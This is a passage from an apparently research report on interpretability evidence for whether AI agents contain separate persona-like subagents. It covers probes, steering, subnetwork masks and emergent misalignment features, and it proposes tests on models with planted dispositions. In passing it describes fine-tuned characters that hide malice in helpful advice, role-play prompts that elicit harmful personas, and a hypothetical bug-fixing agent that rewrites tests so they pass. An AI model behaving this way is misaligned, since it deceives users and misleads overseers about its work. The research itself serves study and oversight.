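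In the same comparison across all 42 ordered pairs of the seven personas, the probe trained on one persona always predicted the other's utilities better than the first persona's own utilities did. The average correlation was about 0.44. An engineer with careful and fast episodes would need the same baseline. The two classes probably agree about most tasks, and a probe would transfer well on those whatever the agent's internal structure, so only the tasks on which the classes disagree are informative.

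The probe's reading could also reverse with the persona. At the end of a reply the researchers had written for Gemma in advance, the average difference between harmful and benign items was −4.52 under the Assistant and +1.15 under the evil persona. This was the only clean reversal on harm. At the end of the user's message on Gemma, and at both positions on Qwen, the evil persona narrowed the gap without reversing it.

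Gilg and colleagues then used steering to test whether choices depend on the direction. They added the Assistant's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. Under every persona, the probability that Gemma chose a given task rose from about 0.05 with the direction subtracted to about 0.95 with it added. An earlier write-up, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, had described the steering effect as weak but statistically significant. The later effect is too large to dismiss, but the researchers extended the range of steering strengths after seeing results and call that range exploratory.

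When steered, the evil persona chose whichever task received the boost, including helpful ones. This is evidence against the explanation that the direction makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely, since that would push the evil persona towards harmful tasks wherever steering was applied. Moving the persona prompt to an earlier message left most of the effect intact, with probabilities running from 0.10 to 0.90. The probe also came from an Assistant that had no persona prompt to follow.

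### How much the personas share

In an early abstract, Gilg and colleagues called the preference representation "largely shared across personas". In the October 2026 version, they say that some preference information transfers, a weaker claim that fits the results better.

When a probe trained on one persona was applied to another (leaving the Assistant out of both roles), its predictions correlated at 0.43 with the preferences of the persona being tested and at 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on. So a probe trained on the strategist and applied to the slacker still gives predictions closer to the strategist's preferences. The predictions correlated at only 0.38 with the Assistant's preferences, and after adjusting for the two personas involved, they matched the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's. The Assistant's preferences therefore did not underlie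 those of the other personas, contrary to what some versions of the shoggoth view might suggest.

Probes also differed in how well they transferred to other personas. The contrarian's probe predicted its own persona least accurately and transferred best, while the slacker's predicted its own persona most accurately and transferred worst. Perhaps the slacker's choices depend so heavily on effort that a probe can predict them from effort alone, which would help little with other personas. Training on several personas at once improved transfer. With the number of tasks held at 2,000, the average correlation on an unseen persona rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. One would expect this if each persona's activations mix a shared component with features specific to that persona, and training on varied personas helps the probe separate them.

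The probes' directions look almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09 between personas. This counts for less than it seems to. The correlation between two probes' predictions is

$$\frac{w_1^{\top}\Sigma\,w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^{\top}\Sigma\,w_1)(w_2^{\top}\Sigma\,w_2)}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, and cosine similarity leaves $\Sigma$ out. Take $w_1=(0.3,\,0.954,\,0)$ and $w_2=(0.3,\,0,\,0.954)$, which have a cosine of 0.09. If activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the other two, the predictions correlate at $9/9.91\approx0.91$. Two probes can therefore point in very different directions and still read nearly the same thing.

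The preference direction is not unique. Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this. The second direction tracked the preferences of a wider set of personas about as well as the first, with median correlations of 0.55 and 0.58, but only the first generalized well to unfamiliar topics. Deleting the first direction while Gemma was choosing left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged, whereas deleting a random direction changed between 3% and 25% of them. The preference direction can influence Gemma's choices, but Gemma doesn't need it to choose. Other directions could carry the same information, and some might be specific to particular personas.

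*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted directions for traits such as assertiveness under different prompted personas and found that the same trait was encoded differently depending on the persona. These differences corresponded to differences in how well probes worked and in what steering did. Personas could still partly share a preference scale, since a network might represent "I want this" the same way across personas but not "I am being assertive". The result is nonetheless another reason not to assume that a direction found under one persona is typical.

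### Personas trained into the weights

Gilg and colleagues tested characters created by prompting, which leaves the network unchanged, and by fine-tuning, which changes it. The results for the fine-tuned characters conflict.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary model's probe beat the utility baseline on all eleven fine-tuned characters tested. One character was trained to hide malice in apparently helpful advice. Its utilities correlated with the ordinary model's at −0.14, while the probe's predictions correlated with them at 0.25, almost the same pattern as the evil persona on Gemma. These figures use the best-performing layer for each character, which inflates them somewhat.

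A sadist persona trained on Qwen-3.5-122B picked the harmful task over the benign one 78% of the time. The Assistant's probe scored 0.94 on the Assistant's own utilities but −0.10 on the sadist's. The sadist's probe scored 0.71 on the sadist's own utilities and +0.05 on the Assistant's. The sadist had roughly reversed the Assistant's ranking of topics, so a probe that still tracked the Assistant's preferences should have scored clearly below zero on the sadist. The near-zero score suggests that the direction found in the Assistant had mostly stopped carrying either persona's preferences.

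This is the best evidence in the study for separate preference representations, but it compares the original Qwen with a retrained one, not two dispositions within a single network. The training could also have left one mechanism in place and changed how it encodes preferences. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports a similar change in how Llama 3.3 70B represents truth. After training that caused emergent misalignment, a new truth probe had a cosine of only about 0.58 with the old one. The old probe still detected the shift in what the model represented as true, so a change of that size would probably not explain a probe's complete failure on Qwen.

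Sturgeon and colleagues also give a reason to expect prompted and trained personas to differ. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin and measured the models' activations on false claims that the figure would have believed. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers moved these claims only 5% of the way from the average reading for false statements to the average for true ones, and the model defended them 14% of the time when challenged. In the emergently misaligned model, falsehoods about historical atrocities moved 28% of the way, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time. A more thorough method of character training moved claims 12% of the way, but its characters defended them most often, at 62%. If prompted characters are this shallow, successful transfer between them is weak evidence about a disposition that training has built in.

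Steering failed on Qwen as well. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, the largest swing in choice probability at the usual strength was 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma, and stronger steering barely helped. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, and steering a single direction is known to work less well in such models. Gilg and colleagues also suggest that a smaller network may use a common representation for its personas because it has less capacity, while a larger one keeps them separate. The comparison includes only one model of each kind, so it can't show which explanation is right.

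### Readings that reverse during a conversation

Transfer can also fail within one network and one conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, mostly on Gemma 3 27B. To keep the probe from simply learning which answer the model was expected to give, they included in the training data a game of "opposite day", in which the model gives wrong answers on purpose. For each question, they then subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one, and added up the differences. A negative total means that false answers score as more factual than true ones overall.

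One experiment replayed a scripted conversation about chakras in which the model eventually describes itself as a god. Readings on basic science stayed roughly the same, but readings on chakras reversed, and the model's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to zero. A conversation about whether the model was conscious had a similar effect. Science-fiction stories on related themes had much less effect, which suggests that the role the model appears to have played matters more than the subject.

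The most relevant experiment is a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. As Gemma processed each side's turns, the factuality reading swung back and forth along a single direction, so the two sides did not need separate representations of what counts as true. This is about as close as the literature comes to two parts taking turns in one transcript. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the swings as role-play rather than changes in what the model believes.

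The effect of steering could also reverse with context. In an empty conversation, steering along a related direction made the model more inclined to answer "yes" to questions about chakras, but after the chakra conversation it made the model more inclined to answer "no". The effect on the consciousness questions stayed the same throughout. If a probe fails to transfer from careful to fast episodes, the cause may therefore be different transcripts rather than different classes. An engineer could measure how much a probe's accuracy drops between careful episodes with very different transcripts, and count only a larger drop from careful to fast episodes as evidence that the classes differ.

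### What makes a persona one individual

In *Where is the Mind?*, Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, who also worked on the preference study, defend three candidates for what would count as a single mind in a language model, if anything does. The first is the model as it runs through one conversation. The second is a stretch of a conversation during which one persona is active, so switching personas would mean switching minds. The third is the set of mechanisms that contribute to a model's behaviour whenever a given persona is active, in any conversation.

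The argument for the first candidate is that much carries over from one word to the next. A transformer, the standard design for language models, stores intermediate results for every token and reuses them later. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, for example, a representation of the final word, "rabbit", was active before the second line began. Personas can also persist through these stored results, as Beckmann and Butlin showed in a small experiment on one conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to speak as Aura. They edited the stored results at the model's own earlier words without changing the text. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten, and the edited one called itself a "language model" ten times out of ten. The transcript-swapping control described earlier would replace both the text and the stored results.

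The argument for the second and third candidates is that personas have coherent values, while a conversation may not. The main difficulty for the second is that a new persona starts with access to the old one's memories. The main difficulty for the third is that nothing passes between two conversations in which the same persona appears.

Beckmann and Butlin suggest that personas largely share their circuitry, with a few directions adjusting how it operates, and they don't think this rules out personas being minds. That seems right on the second view, which requires a coherent set of dispositions but not separate machinery. Shared circuitry is a more serious problem for subagents than for persona-minds, because a subagent as defined here has to be separable from the rest of the system. It is also awkward for the third view, because if two personas use nearly the same mechanisms, their two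 minds would be nearly the same set of mechanisms.

### Separate parts with a common scale

Two separate subagents could express their preferences on the same internal scale. Suppose an agent has a careful mechanism that computes $3\times\text{care}+\text{speed}$ and a separate fast mechanism that computes $\text{care}+3\times\text{speed}$, and whichever is active writes its result along the same direction in the activations. A thorough fix with a care of 2 and a speed of 0 gets 6 from the careful mechanism and 2 from the fast one, while a quick patch with a care of 0 and a speed of 2 gets 2 and 6. A probe trained on careful episodes would read fast ones perfectly, and steering along that direction would work in both, even though the two calculations have no parts in common.

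A classifier trained on some minds can work on another that is clearly separate. *Identifying Core Affect in Individuals from fMRI Responses* trained classifiers on some people's brain activity while they watched and listened to recordings, then used them to identify whether another person's feelings were pleasant or unpleasant.

There is also reason to expect a common scale because a language model's later layers have to turn a preference into an answer whichever persona is active, and training may favour a single format that they can always read. Gilg and colleagues found signs of a shared format like this in the default Assistant. When they replaced the activations at the end of the user's message with those from a prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order, Gemma's choice flipped in 57% of cases. Replacing activations at a single layer worked mainly in layers 25 to 34,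 while steering the activations on the tasks themselves worked in layers 17 to 26. The model seems to evaluate the tasks first, then store a choice that later layers read. Two subagents could therefore evaluate tasks differently but share the later steps.

A common scale would even help subagents work together. The parts of a transformer add their outputs to a running total, so if two mechanisms wrote their utilities to the same direction, the utilities would add up, as in the logarithmic pool.

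The transfer test therefore cannot settle the matter in either direction:

| Arrangement inside the agent | Does a probe transfer? | Does damage to the fast calculation spare the careful one? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mechanisms, separate scales | No | Yes |
| Separate mechanisms, common scale | Yes | Yes |
| One mechanism with changing weights, stable code | Yes | No |
| One mechanism with changing weights, code that changes too | No | No |

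The results for prompted personas on Gemma are hard to reconcile with the strict version of the first row, in which each persona has an entirely separate way of representing value. They fit the second and third rows about equally well. The third is simpler, particularly for personas that exist only because a prompt describes them, since one general ability to work out what a described character would like could produce all six. That argument is weaker for the bug-fixing agent, because its careful and fast episodes begin from the same prompt.

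To separate the second row from the third, the engineer has to examine the computation that feeds the shared direction. She could trace which components write to it in careful episodes and which in fast ones. If the same components write to it in both and only their inputs differ, the case for two subagents is weak. If two different groups of components write to it, they may be separate mechanisms, and she can try disabling one group to see whether the other style survives.

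## Whether one disposition can be isolated and removed

If the bug-fixing agent has separate careful and fast mechanisms, an engineer should be able to disable one without disabling the other. Neuropsychologists reason the same way about brain injuries. If one patient loses fluent speech but still understands others, and another has the opposite problem, speaking and understanding probably depend on partly different brain regions. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. In an AI system, disabling mechanism A should remove behaviour A but not behaviour B, disabling mechanism B should do the reverse, and neither should impair general ability.

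Suppose an engineer removes some of an agent's components, and it stops being careful but still patches errors quickly. This is weak evidence that she has isolated a disposition. Careful work takes more steps than fast work, so almost any damage could hurt it more, and she may only have made the agent worse at long tasks. To rule that out, she needs to find other components whose removal stops the quick patching but leaves the agent careful.

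She also can't just count careful and fast choices, because an agent that makes fewer careful choices automatically makes more fast ones. It is better to copy episodes after the agent has settled into a style, disable the components in the copies, and look at the careful and fast episodes separately. The figures below are invented and start from the two classes used earlier.

| What the engineer does (invented figures) | Careful choices in careful episodes | Fast choices in fast episodes |
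|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| Separate mechanisms: disables A | 50% | 80% |
| Separate mechanisms: disables B | 80% | 50% |
| Shared mechanism: disables A | 55% | 56% |
| Shared mechanism: disables B | 57% | 54% |
| One weight: pushes it towards speed | 50% | 94% |
| One weight: pushes it towards care | 94% | 50% |

If the two styles use separate mechanisms, damaging one makes the agent choose at random in one kind of episode. If a router instead handed control to the surviving mechanism, careful choices would fall to 20%. Damage to any part of a shared mechanism hurts both styles.

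The last two rows show how a single preference weight can imitate a double dissociation. Pushing the log-odds by 1.39 towards speed removes the preference for care in careful episodes, while fast episodes remain fast. Pushing towards care does the opposite. Someone who only checked that the other style survived would wrongly conclude that the agent has two mechanisms. The evidence for a single weight is that the push towards speed also raises fast episodes to 94%, whereas disabling a separate careful mechanism should leave them at 80%.

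She should also disable equally many randomly chosen components as a control, and check that the agent can still fix bugs. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, similarly requires that removing a candidate mechanism worsen the matching measure more than the others. Only one of its 300 double-dissociation tests passed.

### Skills that come apart

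Large language models contain parts that nearly meet this standard, at least for cognitive skills. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the right answer. They took the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task, replaced their activations with those from the other problem in the pair, and measured accuracy on all the other tasks.

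Disabling one domain's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The pattern held in both directions for all four domains, though the gap was larger for some than for others. Disabling language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by under 0.5% elsewhere, while disabling social-reasoning neurons lowered it by 7.9% on other social-reasoning tasks and 2.0% elsewhere. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average gave similar results. When Han and colleagues read the outputs, they found that models with disabled language neurons made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned as before, while models with disabled physical-reasoning neurons reached wrong conclusions in good English.

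Training can therefore produce separable parts that nobody designed. These parts support skills, though, and the careful and fast styles presumably use the same ones. An agent needs to understand code whether it writes a thorough fix or only patches the visible error. If the styles have separate mechanisms, they would have to be in whatever makes the agent prefer one plan to the other, and Han and colleagues did not look for that.

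### Masks that produce a persona

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, make the most direct claim that dispositions have their own parts. They argue that a language model already contains a subnetwork for each of many personas, and that deleting the other weights exposes it. Their method, which needs no training, runs the model on a small set of texts typical of a persona and gives each weight a score,

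$$S_{ij}=|w_{ij}|\,A_j .$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ in one layer, and $A_j$ is the average size of that input's activation on the persona's texts. For each output, the method keeps the weights with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The list of weights to keep is called a mask.

For opposed personas, such as one that seeks power and one that rejects it, they use a contrastive score:

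$$S_{ij}=|w_{ij}|\;\phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^{+}_{ij}-\mu^{-}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sigma^{+}_{ij}+\sigma^{-}_{ij}}+\varepsilon}\right).$$

The fraction is the difference between the average activations under the two personas, $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$, divided by a measure of the activations' spread. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\phi$ is a non-decreasing function. A weight therefore scores highly if it is large and its input is more active under the first persona. Another contrastive version gives each weight an ordinary pruning score for each persona, rescales the scores, and takes the difference.

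On a test of power-seeking answers, Llama-2-13B scored 41.0% when a prompt described the persona, 54.0% with a mask from the contrastive formula above, 56.5% with a mask from the other contrastive version and 64.0% after fine-tuning. Both masks scored clearly higher than the prompt, but each question has two options, so guessing should score about 50%. Every score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions and a standard error of 3.5 points, so 56.5% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Scores for wealth-seeking were higher, at 44.0% with the prompt, up to 66.0% with a contrastive mask and 71.0% after fine-tuning.

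The masks are weak evidence for separate subnetworks. Ye and colleagues also built masks for the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types, which combine four pairs of opposed traits, though they acknowledge that Myers–Briggs is not a validated psychological test. Masks for opposed traits differed by only 0.75% to 1.34%. Each mask keeps 40% of the weights, and two random masks of that size would differ on 48% of positions. If the reported figures are shares of all positions, even the most different pair shares about 98% of its kept weights. The score favours large weights with active inputs, and most of those are probably needed to produce any text at all.

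Even small differences between masks sometimes mattered. The more successful of the two main pruning methods produced the intended personality type up to 75% of the time. The other method reached 43.75% with equally sparse masks. Some masks produced a neighbouring type instead. For example, the INFJ mask produced INFP. Activations under the INFJ and INFP masks had a cosine similarity of 0.988 near the top of the network.

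The contrastive masks are separate because the procedure excludes the inputs it chooses for the "seek" persona from the "reject" mask. The same procedure would also separate masks built from two random halves of the same text, so the separation is not evidence of how the model was organised beforehand.

Mixing masks also had graded effects. When Ye and colleagues combined 70% of an introversion mask with 30% of a thinking mask, introverted answers rose from 5 to 8 out of 14, and thinking answers from 8 to 10 out of 20. They present this as continuous control over personas, which is hard to distinguish from adjusting preference weights.

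The masks left general ability mostly intact. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 37.8% to 36.2% at worst. However, guessing gives 25%, so even losing all of the knowledge that MMLU tests would have lowered the score by only about 13 points.

### Whether the whole network uses the subnetwork

Even a perfect mask would show only that some subset of the weights can produce the behaviour when the rest are removed. Suppose ten components each contribute to the agent's log-odds of choosing the careful plan, with five adding 1 and five subtracting 1. The intact agent has log-odds of zero and chooses each plan half the time. If the engineer deletes the five negative components, the agent chooses the careful plan 99.3% of the time, and if she deletes the five positive ones instead, it chooses the fast plan just as often. She has found a careful subnetwork and a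 fast one, even though all ten components contribute to every choice the intact agent makes. A version of this problem arises for probabilities, where Lee and colleagues proved that any agent can be split into subagents on paper.

To show that the whole network uses a subnetwork, researchers would have to delete only the weights that are special to one persona from the intact model. That persona should disappear while the others remain. Ye and colleagues did not run this test, but they did something close to the reverse on Llama-3-8B, which answers like an ENFJ without a mask. They applied the INFP mask and then restored the deleted weights of one component at a time. Restoring one component in an early layer changed the split between thinking and feeling answers from 3–17 to 9–11, and between perceiving and judging answers from 15–4 to 6–13.

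They conclude that the restored weights were necessary for encoding INFP. It seems more accurate to say that the INFP behaviour depended on those weights being absent. The experiment shows which layers matter for the change. Restoring most attention layers, for example, had little effect. But it doesn't show that the intact model contains an INFP mechanism.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a much stricter test of what counts as a mechanism. Their method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces,

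$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top},$$

and learns which few pieces matter for each input. The output should stay nearly the same when any combination of the other pieces is removed, including combinations chosen by an adversary to do as much damage as possible. This standard would reject both subnetworks in the ten-component example. If someone claimed that only the five positive components mattered, an adversary could delete the negative ones and the agent's choices would change completely.

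*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq and Braun, 2025) demonstrated an earlier method on toy models that removed random combinations instead. The adversarial version works on a real but very small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how this model closes brackets and chooses gendered pronouns, and they edited its weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions. Nobody has yet applied the method to something like carefulness in an agent, but it is the right kind of test because it starts from the computation the intact network performs.

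### Directions in the activations

Most attempts to isolate a disposition work on activations rather than weights. Chen and colleagues studied persona vectors, the trait directions mentioned earlier. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work as evidence that such directions can control traits and that post-training can shift a model's character along them, often unexpectedly.

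In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, steering shifts a persona's log-odds in proportion to the steering strength, much as changing a preference weight would. Two subagents whose influence changes gradually could produce the same shift, but the shift doesn't require subagents. Evidence for a part that can be switched on or off would therefore have to come from something other than successful steering.

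*A toxic persona.* In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the emergent misalignment described earlier, in which narrow training on bad answers makes a model broadly harmful. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most when GPT-4o was trained on bad advice. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

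The strongest of the ten is most active on text that quotes morally questionable characters, so they named it the toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* and found single features that raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. Steering misaligned models with single features also returned that rate to nearly its original level.

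The best evidence here for separate parts is that some of these features have distinct effects. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions but not state more falsehoods, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm and satire could make it state falsehoods. A double dissociation would also require that subtracting each feature leave the other's behaviour intact. However, each training set used to produce the misaligned models led to its own pattern of misbehaviour, and none of these patterns matched that of any single feature.

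The toxic persona feature's activity seems to increase gradually. When Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad answers in the training data, the feature became substantially more active at only 5%, while measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and at a much higher share for code. A smooth tendency that affects behaviour only once it is strong enough would produce this pattern. However, the activity figures are averages over prompts, so there could be a sudden jump on a few prompts that the averages don't reveal.

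Subtracting a feature can also cancel a behaviour whose cause lies elsewhere, leaving the mechanism in place. Wang and colleagues came closer to removal by retraining a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training on good health advice reduced its misaligned answers to 0.5%, but it was still more likely to write insecure code than a model retrained on secure code. The broad misalignment can therefore fade while more of the insecure coding habit remains. A double dissociation would also require the reverse, reducing the coding habit while more of the misalignment remains. Retraining may also have suppressed the misaligned disposition rather than deleted it.

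Deleting the feature entirely might damage other abilities. Marks and colleagues describe features for traits such as secrecy and sarcasm. These features are active when a model reads about people with those traits, and they produce the same traits in the Assistant when researchers inject them. Vetter and colleagues traced their misalignment features to web documents about villains and domination. A model without such a feature might be worse at writing or recognising a villain, so a test of general ability should include fiction as well as mathematics.

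In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues developed the direction that Yoo and colleagues later compared across languages. To compute it, they had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, and again in their default persona.

Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to adopt another identity. Without steering, Qwen prompted to be a debugger and asked its name said it was Qwen. With some steering it became Alex Carter, an experienced software developer, and with more it became C-17, who prays to the god of the code. Smoothly increasing the steering can produce characters that differ in kind, so the axis might select among discrete personas. But the models also gave mixed performances in the original role-play, still identifying as an AI while showing some of the role's traits.

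To keep a model near its default, Lu and colleagues capped its drift along the axis with the rule

$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\,0).$$

The cap acts only when the activations $h$ fall below a threshold $\tau$ along the axis $v$, moving them back up to it. The threshold is close to the typical value for the Assistant. Without the cap, the test prompts, which ask a model to play a harmful character, succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% with no loss on four tests of general ability. The layers and threshold were chosen using these same kinds of test, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

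Capping is a useful safety method, but it doesn't show that a harmful part has been disabled. Characters equally far from the Assistant can behave very differently, and a demon gave more harmful responses than an angel. The axis seems to measure how far the model has moved from its default rather than what it has moved towards.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mainly on the user's latest message and not on where the model was before. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. The model therefore did not behave as if a part had taken control and kept it. They note, however, that the message itself depends on the earlier conversation, which could hide some persistence.

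### Whether the isolated part pursues a goal

Even if the engineer finds components whose removal eliminates only the fast style, those components could implement a habit rather than pursue a goal.

To find out, she can combine removal with the earlier test, in which she blocks the agent's usual shortcut. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that when the agent can skip the test suite, in 5% of fast episodes it rewrites tests to make them pass. She then makes skipping impossible. If rewriting rises to 40% with the components intact but stays at 5% without them, the components contribute to a flexible search for shortcuts. If it stays at 5% either way, they probably implement a habit. The new shortcut should be one the agent wasn't trained to take in that situation, because otherwise it could just be a second habit.

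A single agent that puts a high weight on speed would also look for another shortcut, so finding new means is not enough by itself to distinguish a subagent from a preference weight. The case for a subagent also requires that removing the components responsible for this search eliminates the flexible pursuit of speed but leaves the agent pursuing care as flexibly as before.

An early experiment of this kind, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), used a much simpler system, a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. Three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing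 the cheese, so the choice depended partly on context.

They found 11 channels (grids of activations), out of 128 in one layer, that tracked the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's most likely move at the point where the two routes parted changed in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising one activation out of 32,768 could send the network to a location with no cheese. The walls differed from maze to maze, so the network had to find a suitable route each time, which is modest evidence of flexible pursuit. Raising an activation worked best for locations near the usual path to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better, which suggests that other parts of the network were tracking it too.

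Mini and colleagues also partly showed a double dissociation. They computed a cheese vector by subtracting the activations without cheese from those with it, and a corner vector by a similar comparison. Subtracting the cheese vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding the corner vector made it more likely to go for the corner, but subtracting that vector did not make it less likely to.

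Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it may have removed the network's information about the cheese rather than its preference for reaching it. An engineer could confuse the same two things in the bug-fixing agent. If she disables the components that estimate the risk of deleting a file, the agent will stop asking for confirmation, even if it has a single set of preferences and still gives risk the same weight. She can check by having the altered agent rate the risk of several deletions. If its ratings are as accurate as before but no longer affect its actions, she has probably changed its preferences rather than its knowledge.

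## Testing the methods on models with planted dispositions

Nobody knows how often the tests described so far give the right answer. If an engineer finds two peaks, a stable class or a removable component in her bug-fixing agent, she has no independent way to check whether the agent has discrete preferences. To learn how far to trust a test, she can run it on models trained to have a known disposition and count how often it is right.

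The count has to include models without discrete preferences, because false alarms can easily outnumber hits. Suppose a test flags 90% of models that have discrete dispositions and 20% of those that don't, and suppose one model in ten has them. (All three figures are invented.) Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 90 of the 100 with discrete dispositions and 180 of the other 900. The probability that a flagged model really has them is

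$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.2}=\frac{0.09}{0.27}=\frac13 .$$

So only one positive finding in three is right. Raising the hit rate to 100% would increase that share only to 36%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 5% would increase it to two thirds. Requiring two tests of this quality to agree would increase it to 69% if their errors were unrelated, but they probably aren't, because a wide, smooth spread of preference weights can cause false alarms in several of the tests at once.

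### Four kinds of model with known answers

The design below is this report's own, and no published study seems to have run it. The trainers start from one base model and teach copies of it to choose between careful and fast plans for fixing bugs. Every job belongs to one of ten projects and has a deadline $h$ hours away, where $h$ is between 0 and 10. They make four kinds of model:

1. A *fixed* model has one set of preference weights, whatever the deadline, and chooses the careful plan half the time.
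2. A *sliding* model has one weight on care that rises smoothly with the time available. Its probability of choosing the careful plan is $0.2+0.06h$.
3. A *switching* model has two sets of weights, one that gives the careful plan a probability of 20% and one that gives it 80%. Each project has its own threshold (half an hour, an hour and a half, and so on up to nine and a half hours), and the model uses the careful set when the deadline is further away than that.
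4. A *blended* model has the same two sets, but combines them by logarithmic pooling. The careful set gains influence as the deadline moves away, at a rate that matches the sliding model.

| Model | Careful choices, 2 hours left | Careful choices, 5 hours left | Discrete types? | Separate parts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 50% in every episode | 50% in every episode | No | No |
| Sliding | 32% in every episode | 50% in every episode | No | No |
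| Switching | 20% in eight projects, 80% in two | 20% in five projects, 80% in five | Yes | Yes |
| Blended | 32% in every episode | 50% in every episode | No | Yes |

If the projects are equally common, the last three models have the same average at every whole-hour deadline, so no test can tell them apart from these averages. The trainers can use the thresholds to check the switching model by sorting its episodes by project and confirming that each project shows one of the two rates.

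The sliding and blended models match in every episode as well, since a logarithmic pool of two logit choosers is itself one logit chooser. A list of the blended model's choices would be the same data that trains a sliding model, so the trainers can't create the blended model by training a network on the right choices. They have to build in its two parts.

One way to do this is gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in 2024. In ordinary training, each example can adjust every weight in a network. Gradient routing lets the trainer choose which weights each example may adjust, so careful examples could change one region of the network and fast examples another. Cloud and colleagues checked the separation by disabling a region and testing whether the matching ability disappeared, and they reported that this worked for unlearning. They planted abilities and behaviours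 rather than preference weights, and the parts were discrete by design. They also knew where the parts were, so their results don't show whether an analyst without that knowledge could have found them.

In the four-model design, the switching and blended models would each have a careful region and a fast region. The fixed and sliding models should also have two regions, but with examples assigned to them at random. Otherwise an analyst could pass the test by detecting signs of the routing rather than separate preferences. The trainers would also have to confirm that disabling one region has the intended effect, because the rest of the network may learn some of the same preferences.

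The analysts receive the models under random codes, don't know how many there are of each kind, and write down their thresholds before they begin. They may answer "can't tell", but those answers go in a separate column, since an analyst could otherwise avoid false alarms by declining every hard case.

Each test gets one score for detecting discrete types and another for detecting separate parts. Only the switching model should show two peaks when five hours remain. An analyst who reports two peaks in a blended model has raised a false alarm about types, even though the model has two parts. A test that disables components should find separate parts in both the switching and the blended models.

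False alarms also need to be counted separately for each kind of model. With 20 of each kind, a test that flagged every sliding model as discrete and never flagged a fixed or blended one would have an overall false-alarm rate of only 33%, despite being wrong about every sliding model. Even 20 models give only a rough estimate. If a test flags four of the 20 sliding models, the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 8% to 42%. In the earlier example, where the test detects 90% of discrete models and one model in ten is discrete, this would mean that anywhere from 19% to 55% of positive findings are correct.

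### Preferences that researchers have planted

The closest published work to the fixed model is *Self-Interpretability*, by Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025). They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. Each character had five random preference weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options, and always picked the option with the higher weighted sum. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, without stating the weights.

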